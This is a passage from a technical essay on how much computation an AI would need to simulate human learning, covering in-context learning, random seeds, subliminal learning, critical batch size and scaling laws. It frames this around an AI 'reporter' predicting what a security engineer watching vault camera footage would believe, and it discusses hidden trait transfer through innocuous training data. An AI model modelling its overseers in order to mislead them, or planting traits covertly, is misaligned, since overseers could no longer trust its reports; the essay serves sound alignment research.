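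An AI can also store the result of part of the training and repeat only the rest. Suppose it needs 1,000 specialized versions of the 70-billion-weight network, each trained on a further million tokens of its own. Storing every version in full takes 1.12 quadrillion bits. The AI could instead store the general network once, along with each specialist's extra training data, which adds only 2.5 billion bits in total at 2.5 bits per token. Each time it needed a specialist, it would repeat the last million tokens of training. That takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 6,000 times as many as a direct answer, or seven minutes on the processor that would need 200 years for the whole run.

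### Learning from the prompt

Language models do something similar in *in-context learning*, when they learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. Processing 100,000 tokens of examples takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is a third as many as training on the same tokens and 200 times as many as generating a 500-token answer.

Models also usually save the results of this computation for reuse. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) counts the computation for a response as one pass over the prompt plus a separate amount for each new token, with a cache of intermediate results reused at each token. The cache is much larger than the text. If the network has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers of 16 bits in each layer for every token, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 262 billion bits, while the text takes about 1.7 million at 17 bits per token. A system that keeps only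 the text has a short description but must process all of it again for each question, which it can avoid by storing the far larger cache to answer quickly.

The estimate of 2N operations per token leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the prompt. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* gives a formula for this. For a network with 80 layers and an internal width of 8,192, this computation adds about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token when the prompt is 100,000 tokens long, nearly doubling the total. Even so, reprocessing the prompt for every answer would take well under a minute on the same processor.

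In-context learning is computationally feasible partly because 100,000 tokens is 150 million times fewer than 15 trillion. The other reason is that the weights already contain the results of the original training, so the model repeats only the last and smallest part of the learning.

An AI could predict a particular person in the same way. To predict the security engineer watching the vault, it might prompt a general human model with the camera's manual and some reports of past break-ins. It could then work out what someone who had read them would believe about the footage, without simulating the engineer's whole life. But this method needs a general human model, which developers would be trying to hide.

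## How much does the outcome depend on where learning started?

In the recipe for the 70-billion-weight network, the random seed that fixed the starting weights took only 64 bits. Rebuilding a person's knowledge would also require a starting state, but nobody has a seed that would generate it. How many bits the starting state adds depends on where it came from and how closely the result has to match the original.

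### Seeds, physical randomness and built-in structure

A computer usually produces a network's random-looking starting weights with a *pseudorandom* generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long series of numbers. The same seed always gives the same series. At 16 bits each, 70 billion starting weights take up 1.12 trillion bits, but their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about the combined length of the seed and the generator's code.

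Physical randomness, such as electrical noise in a circuit, has no seed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. If the starting weights came from a physical source, the recipe would have to list almost all of their 1.12 trillion bits, about as many as the finished weights take.

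Physical randomness can also enter training through rounding errors, because graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, note that users of cuDNN, a common software library for these processors, cannot seed this variation and can only switch it off, which makes the calculations about 15 percent slower.

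Built-in structure differs from both kinds of randomness because it contains information about the task. Engineers decide how a network's parts connect, and evolution has shaped the genome. Many image classifiers, for example, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each corner. Changing the random seed usually does little harm, but a network with unsuitable structure may learn the task badly.

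### Changing a single bit

Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source of randomness affects the finished network. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs, varying one source at a time and training 100 networks for each. In one set of runs, they gave every network completely new starting weights. In another, they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

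Changing one bit of the starting weights had almost the same effect as replacing them all. Networks with completely different starting weights disagreed on 10.7 percent of the test images, on average, and networks that started one bit apart disagreed on 10.6 percent. In one pair that started one bit apart, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 points after three, although both networks finished at about 90 percent. A small language model gave similar results, with 17.3 percent disagreement for new starting weights and 17.7 percent for a one-bit change. On the easier task of recognizing handwritten digits, disagreement was only 0.54 percent for new starting weights and 0.30 percent for a one-bit change.

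Changing one bit in linear models left all their test answers the same. Such a model, like the straight line fitted to a million points, has a best fit that training approaches from any starting point. Adding a single *hidden layer*, a layer between the input and the output, made training unstable.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when this instability occurs in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied an image classifier at some point in training, altered the copy slightly, and finished training both versions on the same data in the same order. At the start of training, altering one weight was enough to lead the two versions to different solutions. After 0.5 percent of training, equally small changes had much less effect.

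Larger or continuing disturbances still affect the outcome later in training. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first tenth of the run and then let the data order vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. A description that reproduces one exact network must therefore include the random events throughout training as well as the starting weights.

### Different weights, different behavior

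Two networks can have different weights and still give identical answers. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, x − 1)

for an input x. Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, reverses the order of the terms but leaves the sum unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Recording which order a network uses takes about 8,500 bits, none of which affects its answers.

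Kwok and colleagues checked whether their diverging networks differed only in the order of their units. They measured the *barrier* between two networks, which is how much the loss rises along a straight path from one set of weights to the other. If only the order differed, rearranging one network's units to match the other's would remove the barrier. An algorithm that looks for the best match did not reduce it. Kwok and colleagues infer that the networks compute different things, although a better algorithm might find a match. The disagreements that Summers and Dinneen counted are more direct evidence, because reordering units can't change a network's answers.

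The networks still make many of the same mistakes. Two classifiers that each get 10 percent of the images wrong, with independent mistakes, would disagree on at least 18 percent. These networks disagreed on 10.7 percent, so at least 46 percent of each network's mistakes were on images that the other also got wrong. The data and the network's design therefore determine most of the answers, including many of the wrong ones.

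Language models show a similar pattern. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same collection of English text, but runs of the same size differed in their starting weights and data order. Models of the same size reached nearly the same accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time, except for two runs at the largest size, in which the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy suffered.

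The models agreed only moderately on individual questions. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5. On a test with four choices per question and evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Small models probably guess on many questions, so chance may matter most on material that a model has learned little about.

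### Subliminal learning

The starting state can also affect what a network learns from a given set of data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a student, the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. After training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favorite animal.

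A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could cause this. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting network into the teacher, and let J be a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is proportional to

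d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are, a small step can't move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student partly in the same direction. If the student had started from other weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides d, and the calculation would not apply.

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation of this kind and found no transfer between models that had been initialized separately. Later experiments have shown that transfer doesn't require a shared initialization, although the earlier work had suggested that it did. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teachers from two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, to prefer an animal, and then trained students on the teachers' number lists. They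 had to retrain two of the Pythia models because the released versions had the same starting weights, when they were supposed to have different ones.

The table shows the median rise, in percentage points, in the probability that a student names the teacher's animal. It includes only students whose probability was higher than that of every control student. The control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

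| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 35.3 | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or training text (OLMo) only | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 2.5 |

In every row, more students beat all the controls than chance would explain. Transfer was strongest when teacher and student were the same trained model, but such a pair shares all its earlier training as well as its random starting weights. Comparing the second and last rows isolates the effect of the starting weights, which is clear for Pythia and absent for OLMo. When Tang and colleagues instead trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, even pairs from the same trained model had no consistent advantage.

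Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that networks trained on handwritten digits need even less in common for transfer to occur. The hidden layers could start from different random weights, or the student could have a different design, as long as the output layers were compatible.

Arbitrary features of a model's weights seem to carry part of the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If transfer depended on meaningful links between animals and numbers, the noise should have weakened it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the student mainly learns a fixed shift in the model's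 internal activity. The shift's effect on number lists is partly specific to each model, which may explain why transfer between different models is weak.

The training data therefore don't fully determine what a network learns. Someone who rebuilt a network from the same data with a different seed might lose a trait that the original picked up this way. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the student's general instructions in the test differed from those in training. Picking up the trait is also a side effect of learning to continue the lists, which a student with a different starting state can still learn to do.

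### The genome as a starting state

A child's brain starts from a plan in the genome. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the human genome at about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four types, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole genome takes at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 160,000 times as many as the human genome can hold. The genome can't list the brain's connections individually, so it must contain rules for growing them. By contrast, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a full table of which ones connect takes at most about 90,000 bits, and its genome has room for around 200 million.

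Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, named this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and argued that such rules can still produce a lot of innate ability. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In other cases, the genome provides a framework that learning fills in. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn which faces belong to the people around them.

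Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability a short set of rules can specify. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, together with a much smaller "genomic" network. The small network takes the labels of two units in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all the large network's weights. A genomic network with 322 times fewer weights than the large one generated a network that classified 94 percent of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98 percent for an ordinary trained network. With 1,038 times fewer weights, accuracy fell to 79 percent. Finding these rules took repeated training of both networks, much as the genome took many generations to evolve.

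The human genome is 6.4 billion bits long, which is 80 times the length of the code and seed for the 70-billion-weight network but far shorter than a list of a brain's connections. An AI whose world model already included a human genome would still need a model of how cells turn it into a brain, and nobody knows how long that model would be.

### Chance in development

The same genome can produce different brains. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a compressed description that produces somewhat different results each time because decoding it involves randomness. Animals with the same genes show how large these differences can be.

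*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* describes genetically identical fish raised in identical conditions. On the first day after birth, consistent differences between individuals already accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. These early differences predicted behavior at least ten weeks later. Chance before birth may have caused them, though the mothers may also have affected their offspring differently.

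The evidence for chance is more direct in fruit flies. *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of research on individuality, describes a group of visual neurons that each grow toward one of two brain areas, apparently at random. Each fly had between 22 and 68 of these neurons. The difference in their wiring between the left and right sides determined how well a fly oriented itself toward objects. Each fly's performance was stable over time, but its offspring did not inherit it.

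Chance differences can also grow with experience. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 genetically identical mice that lived together for three months in surroundings with more to explore than a standard cage with 40 others in standard cages. The mice with more to explore came to differ more from one another in some traits.

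These chance events are physical randomness, so a description of one exact brain has to record them. For the fly's visual neurons, recording each neuron's choice with one bit would take at most 68 bits. The human total is unknown but could be very large. If one in a thousand of the brain's 100 trillion connections depended on a chance choice between two equally likely outcomes, recording those choices would take 100 billion bits, about 16 times the length of the genome. Many of these choices may not affect behavior, however. *Neuromodulation and Individuality*, another review, notes that circuits with different numbers of neurons and connections can produce seemingly identical behavior.

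### One person or people in general

An AI that had to reproduce one particular person's quirks would need to know the chance events that shaped them. The person's birthplace, genome and surroundings would not be enough, unless the AI's world model also recorded what happened inside the growing brain. A simulation with different chance events would produce someone more like an identical twin, who might hesitate over different details in the vault's camera footage.

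The AI may be able to predict what people commonly believe without knowing the real chance events in the brain's development. It could use a random seed in their place, just as it might generate a typical childhood from one. The language models with different seeds support this by analogy, since they reached similar accuracy in similar stages. But they disagreed on individual questions, which suggests that the substitute would be least reliable in doubtful cases, such as footage with a slight flicker that only some people would find suspicious.

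Averaging could reduce that problem. Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of 20 image classifiers with different random histories. Two such averages disagreed on 2 percent of the images, compared with 10.7 percent for two single networks. Similarly, if a panel instead of one person gave the answers used to train a reporter, an AI might predict the panel's majority view by simulating 20 typical people from 20 short seeds. The seeds would add very little to the length of the description, but the AI would have to simulate 20 upbringings instead of one.

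## How many examples does it take to model one step of learning?

An AI that simulates a network's training or a person's upbringing has to compute a long series of updates. The amount of computation each update takes depends on how many examples it uses. Too few examples make the update unreliable, but beyond a certain number, extra examples hardly improve it.

### Gradient noise

A network's loss is an average over all the data it might receive. The *true gradient* is the slope of that average with respect to each weight. Computing it exactly would require processing all the data, so a training program estimates it by averaging the slopes for a batch of examples. Different batches give different estimates, and this variation is called *gradient noise*.

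Suppose a network has a single weight, and the slope of the loss is −4 for half of the examples and +2 for the other half. The true gradient is the average, −1, so increasing the weight would reduce the loss. But a single random example has an even chance of giving a slope with the wrong sign. The slopes have a standard deviation of 3, and averaging over B examples divides this by the square root of B. With nine examples, the standard deviation is 1, the same size as the true gradient.

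McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a noisy update can reduce the loss. (Their acknowledgments thank Christiano for initial ideas.) They approximate the expected loss after one update as

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

L is the loss before the update, G is the true gradient and ε is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. H describes the curvature of the loss, or how fast the slopes change as the weights change. Σ describes how much the slopes vary between examples, and tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. The second term of the formula is the reduction in loss from moving downhill. The last term is the increase in loss from moving too far. One part of it comes from curvature alone and the other comes from noise, and only the noise part shrinks as the batch grows.

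Choosing the best ε for each batch size gives an expected improvement of

ΔL(B) = ΔLmax / (1 + Bnoise/B)

ΔLmax is the improvement from a noiseless update, and Bnoise, the *gradient noise scale*, is tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG. If the loss curves equally in every direction, H cancels out and leaves the *simple noise scale*:

Bsimple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

This is the total variance of the slopes divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In the one-weight example, it is 9/1 = 9. A batch of one therefore achieves 10 percent of the maximum improvement, a batch of nine achieves 50 percent, and a batch of 81 achieves 90 percent. Increasing the batch from one example to nine makes the improvement per update five times as large, but increasing it from 81 to 729 adds less than 10 percent.

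### The critical batch size

Larger batches reduce the number of updates but increase the number of examples the program has to process. The trade-off is easy to derive if the noise scale stays constant during training. Let Smin be the number of updates a run would need without noise. At batch size B each update makes 1/(1 + Bnoise/B) as much progress, so the run needs S = Smin(1 + Bnoise/B) updates. It processes E = BS = Smin(B + Bnoise) examples, which approaches a minimum of Emin = Smin × Bnoise as the batches get smaller. It follows that

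(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues get the same relation by averaging over a run in which the noise scale changes. They define the *critical batch size* as Bcrit = Emin/Smin, where Emin is the minimum number of examples and Smin the minimum number of updates needed to reach a given loss. They estimate both minimums from actual training runs. If a network needs at least 10 million examples and at least 10,000 updates to reach a certain loss, its critical batch size is 1,000 examples.

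| Batch size | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

At the critical batch size, the run uses twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. With a batch ten times larger, it uses 9,000 fewer updates but 90 million more examples.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions". For instance, it considers only the next update and assumes the best learning rate. So they tested it by training networks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The trade-off formula fitted most of the runs well. Averaged over training, the critical batch size was about 200 images for handwritten digits, 15,000 for the much more varied photographs of ImageNet, and 100,000 tokens for a small language model. For an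 agent playing the video game Dota 2 one-on-one, it was 3 million frames.

The simple noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Harder tasks tended to have larger critical batch sizes, probably because their examples have less in common. The critical batch size also grew during training, often tenfold or more. As a network improves, the true gradient shrinks while the differences between examples remain, so finding the direction of further improvement takes more examples.

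### Measurements in large language models

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text. They define the critical batch size more strictly, as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more updates than it would if doubling the batch size always halved the number of updates. Under McCandlish's formula, this batch size is about a fifth of Emin/Smin, plus a small correction, so numbers from the two definitions are not directly comparable.

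When Zhang and colleagues increased the data in proportion to the model, the critical batch size was about 93.2 × N^0.47 sequences of 512 tokens, with N in millions of weights. This gives about 750 sequences for the smallest model and 2,600 for the largest. When they instead kept the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size was about 621 × N^0.087, so a model 14 times larger had a critical batch size only 26 percent larger. Training a model of fixed size on more data raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing both together, so it depended much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. *OpenGNS* (2026) found a similar pattern in image, language and diffusion models, where the noise scale was roughly the same for models of different sizes once they had reached the same loss.

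In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved at various points in training. They trained each copy on 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens.

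They then trained a 1-billion-weight model, doubling the batch size twice as the critical size grew. The model took 43 percent fewer updates than one trained with small batches throughout and reached a slightly lower loss.

For these models, the simple noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model it did not follow the same trend as the direct measurements. Merrill and colleagues point out that the theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions. Language models usually train with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and their loss may curve much more in some directions than in others. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate. The direct measurements are better evidence, although they depend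 on the assumption that a run that recovers within 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later.

McCandlish's formula implies that a batch of one always uses the least data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that this conflicts with experience of training language models, where very small batches waste data too. Schaipp fitted a formula to 246 results from earlier training runs and found that the best batch size, in tokens, is about 0.667 × D^0.566 for a run on D tokens. For a run on 15 trillion tokens, which is far larger than the runs used for the fit, the formula gives a batch size of 19 million tokens.

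*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies runs with a constant learning rate, which many developers now use for most of training. Small batches needed less data than large ones to reach a high loss, but more data to reach a low one. Batches below a minimum size, which rises as training goes on, could not reach the target loss at all. Both papers still find that very large batches waste data.

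Developers have chosen batch sizes similar to these figures. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that Llama 3's batch size grew during training from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million, while MiniMax-01's grew from 16 million to 128 million.

### The cost of simulating an update

The papers on critical batch size are about training networks efficiently. Applying their results to the cost of simulating a learner is an inference.

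An AI can predict what a finished network will answer by running it once. But to predict how the network would improve with further training, the AI has to find the direction of the next update, which takes roughly a critical batch of examples. Each example needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes more compute than the forward pass.

Suppose the 70-billion-weight network trains on batches of 16 million tokens. Training takes 6N operations per token, so one update takes 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, as many as running the finished network on 48 million tokens. The processor that produces a 500-token answer in 0.07 seconds would need almost two hours for a single update. The full run of 15 trillion tokens has about 940,000 updates, so the total is again 200 years.

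With smaller batches, each update would need less computation, but the simulation would need more updates. By McCandlish's formula, going from the critical size to tiny batches at most halves the number of examples, and the 2026 results suggest the reduction may be even smaller. The critical batch size therefore has little effect on total computation. It mainly affects how much of the work must happen in sequence, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

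More hardware can process a larger batch at once, but the updates must still run in a long series. If 16 million tokens is the critical batch size by McCandlish's definition, even enormous batches could only halve the number of updates, from 940,000 to 470,000. If it is a fifth of the critical size, as the stricter definition suggests, they could cut the number to about 160,000. At a tenth of a second per update, the simulation would still take between 4 and 13 hours for one question, and it would process far more examples than the original training did.

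An AI can work out how one particular example would change a network by computing that example's gradient and applying it, which takes a few passes. It needs a whole batch only to model the gradual improvement that comes from many examples, which is how a network acquires most of its general knowledge.

### Sharing one simulation among many questions

Batch size also limits how much computation a reporter could save during training by reusing a human model. Suppose the reporter contains a recipe for rebuilding a human model. It could run the recipe once, save the result and use it for every question in the current training batch. But training changes the reporter's weights after every batch. If some of those weights specify the recipe, the saved model is then out of date, and the reporter has to run the new recipe.

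The compute needed per question therefore depends on how many questions are in a batch. If the recipe takes as much compute as training the 70-billion-weight network, one simulation again has to cover 90 billion questions before the compute per question falls to that of a direct answer. At 500 tokens per question and answer, a batch of 16 million tokens holds only 32,000 questions, so each question would take nearly 3 million times as much compute as a direct answer.

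The developers could use larger batches, but if the critical batch size were 32,000 questions, training with batches of 90 billion would take nearly 3 million times the minimum number of questions. Nobody knows the critical batch size for a reporter, and it could be much larger than 32,000. The highest average noise scale that McCandlish and colleagues measured was about 24 million, for a team version of Dota 2. Even a batch that size would be almost 4,000 times too small. Adjusting the recipe by gradient descent would take still more computation, since the training program would have to work backward through the entire simulated learning process.

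This obstacle disappears if the recipe stops changing. The AI's world model might already contain a fixed account of how people learn that the reporter could use without changing it. One saved human model would then work for all later batches.

### Typical data instead of the true history

Below the critical batch size, the order of the examples barely affects a network's average progress. Ten small updates on batches of 100 examples change the weights only slightly, so each example's gradient is almost the same whether it comes first or last. The updates add up to nearly the same change as one update on all 1,000 examples, where the gradients are summed and their order doesn't matter. Replacing the examples with others from the same source changes the total only by the gradient noise, which partly cancels out over many updates.

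*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that grouping tokens into larger batches made little difference to the loss when the learning rate was tuned for each batch size. In runs on 10.4 billion tokens, the best losses for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens were within 0.001 of one another. Batches of 2 million tokens came within 0.004, although those runs made an eighth as many updates as the runs with the smallest batches.

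This supports the idea that an AI could simulate a typical childhood from a random seed instead of a person's exact history. That would not reduce the computation much, because the simulation would still have to process about as many examples.

The substitution has limits. Networks with the same loss can still give different answers, as the image classifiers that started one bit apart did. The critical batch size can also depend on the measure of performance. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studied models that predict what users of a service will do next. The critical batch size was about 570 for the loss, but only about a third of that for measures of whether the right prediction ranked near the top.

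The cancellation also works only while the weights change little and the mix of examples stays the same. A batch of 16 million tokens is about a millionth of the 15 trillion in the full run. If a developer trained the network on simple text for the first half and technical text for the second, reversing the order could change the result. Similarly, a simulated childhood would probably need suitable experiences at each age, even if the order within a week didn't matter.

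Rare events, such as a film about thieves who fool a security camera, don't average out either, so the AI would have to add any that matter to the description.

### Learners that do not use gradient descent

All these measurements come from artificial networks. They don't give a critical batch size for a person, because nobody knows whether the brain follows anything like a gradient.

The need for many examples is more general, however. Suppose a learner has to find out whether a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time or 49 percent. If heads counts as 1 and tails as −1, the average is 0.02 or −0.02, and the variance is almost exactly 1. The ratio of the variance to the squared average is 2,500, so the noise in the learner's estimate is still as large as the signal after 2,500 tosses. No brain or computer program can reliably tell from 20 tosses which way the coin leans. McCandlish and colleagues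 note that standard statistical methods for choosing a sample size already use the noise scale implicitly.

Some learners don't need a long series of updates. The usual least-squares method fits a line to a million points in a single calculation. Methods that train networks step by step differ in how well larger batches work. Schaipp cites evidence that Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, allows larger batches. In reinforcement learning, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that correlations between training examples can leave variation that larger batches do not remove.

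People can also learn a lot from one example when the evidence is strong and they already know enough to interpret it. A security guard who reads one sentence in the manual, saying the camera can be made to replay old footage, may answer questions about the diamond differently from then on. But the guard needs knowledge of language, cameras and theft built up over years to understand that sentence, and rebuilding that knowledge from the beginning would mean simulating a very large number of ordinary experiences.

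A brain also changes as events happen, not after a batch of them. If it changes little over an hour or a day, a simulator might combine all the experiences from that period into one update, just as a training program can combine small batches. We don't know how long that period could be or how much computation each update would take. The brain's learning rule might need only information available at each connection, in which case the simulator could skip the backward pass, or it might depend on chemical details that take far more computation to model.

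## Can the outcome of training be predicted without running it?

The figure of 200 years for training the 70-billion-weight network assumes that a modeler has to carry out every update. Physicists can calculate where a thrown ball will land without tracing its whole flight. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask what a comparable theory of AI training would look like. With such a theory, an AI might keep only a short description of how people learn and quickly calculate what an adult would believe without simulating an upbringing, which would make the thesis wrong.

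### Exact formulas

Some learners do have a formula of this kind. In the network with a single weight, which went from 1 to 1.8 in its first training step, the best weight is 3 and every step removes 40 percent of the remaining distance. After t steps the weight is

3 − 2 × 0.6ᵗ

This gives 2.99993 after 20 steps, without computing the first 19. The least-squares method likewise finds the best line through a million points directly. Both shortcuts work because the slope of the error changes in proportion to the weights, so each update repeats the same simple operation.

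Most networks lack this property, partly because their layers multiply weights together. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes special cases that mathematicians can still solve. One is the *deep linear network*, which leaves out operations such as replacing negative results with zero. For suitable data and starting weights, exact equations describe its whole training and show that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. But its outputs are only weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has.

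Another solvable case is a network with extremely wide layers. So many weights contribute to each output that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the answer. When the weights move so little, the output changes almost in proportion to them, and training follows the same mathematics as fitting a line. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much a training step on one input, x′, changes the network's output for another input, x:

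K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose K is 6 for a photograph paired with itself and 3 for that photograph paired with a second one. A training step on the first photograph that raises the output for it by 0.5 will also raise the output for the second by 0.25.

In the infinitely wide limit, with the usual scaling of the starting weights, the kernel stays the same throughout training. If training reduces the squared error to zero, the finished network's output for any input x is

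f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X stands for all the training inputs, y for their right answers and f₀ for the untrained network. The formula takes the untrained network's errors on the training data and uses the kernel to work out how correcting them would change the answer for x.

Even this formula takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. K(X, X) is a table with a row and a column for every training example, so 15 trillion examples would give it about 2 × 10²⁶ entries. Filling it in would take more operations than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ in the whole training run. Approximations can require less computation, but the formula also describes real networks poorly. With a fixed kernel, the network's internal representations barely change during training, whereas real networks usually learn new ones. For this reason, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes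 that the fixed-kernel limit "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Simon and colleagues note that this limit often greatly overestimates how many examples a network needs.

The same network can behave either way. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a smaller one. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the smaller network's features. Theorists can also describe very wide networks that learn features, but they generally have to follow the whole population of units through training, so they have no comparable one-step formula.

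Simon and colleagues cite evidence that *fine-tuning*, further training of an already trained language model, is close to the fixed-kernel case. A formula might therefore replace the last million tokens of training for each of the 1,000 specialized networks, but it would still have to start from the general network.

### Scaling laws

Developers do routinely forecast one result of training, the final loss. A *scaling law* is an equation fitted to the results of smaller runs, often of the form

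L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other five numbers. An equation like this gave the estimate of 2.7 bits per token for the 70-billion-weight network. Evaluating it takes a few operations, and the runs behind it can be fairly cheap. A network with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the data, needs a ten-thousandth of the computation, which is about a week on the processor that would need 200 years for the full run.

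The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it doesn't determine what the network will answer to a particular question. It doesn't always determine performance on a whole test either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed earlier results and found that test performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

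*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict test accuracy from the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44 percent better than a standard type of scaling law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss corresponds to ability across networks of different sizes and designs, as long as they train on the same data. This could help a modeler who kept the data fixed to predict overall ability, but not single answers.

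Another approach is to run only the beginning of training. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) examined 23,788 small training runs and found that measurements from the first few passes through the data often predicted success or failure. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a partly trained language model was a better guide to what the finished model would memorize than a smaller, fully trained one. This suggests that some details depend on the particular run, so a modeler would have to carry out at least part of it to predict them.

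### Influence functions and datamodels

Another kind of shortcut starts from a finished network and predicts how its answers would change if it had been trained on different data. A *datamodel* is a function that makes this prediction directly from the choice of training data. One way to build a datamodel is to use *influence functions*, which measure how much each training example affects a given output.

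Give every training example an importance of 1, so that setting it to 0 removes the example. The influence of example i on the network's loss for some question is the slope of that loss with respect to the example's importance, wᵢ. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples S is

change in loss ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

where f is the loss for the question. If three examples have influences of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, removing all three should lower the loss by about 0.04.

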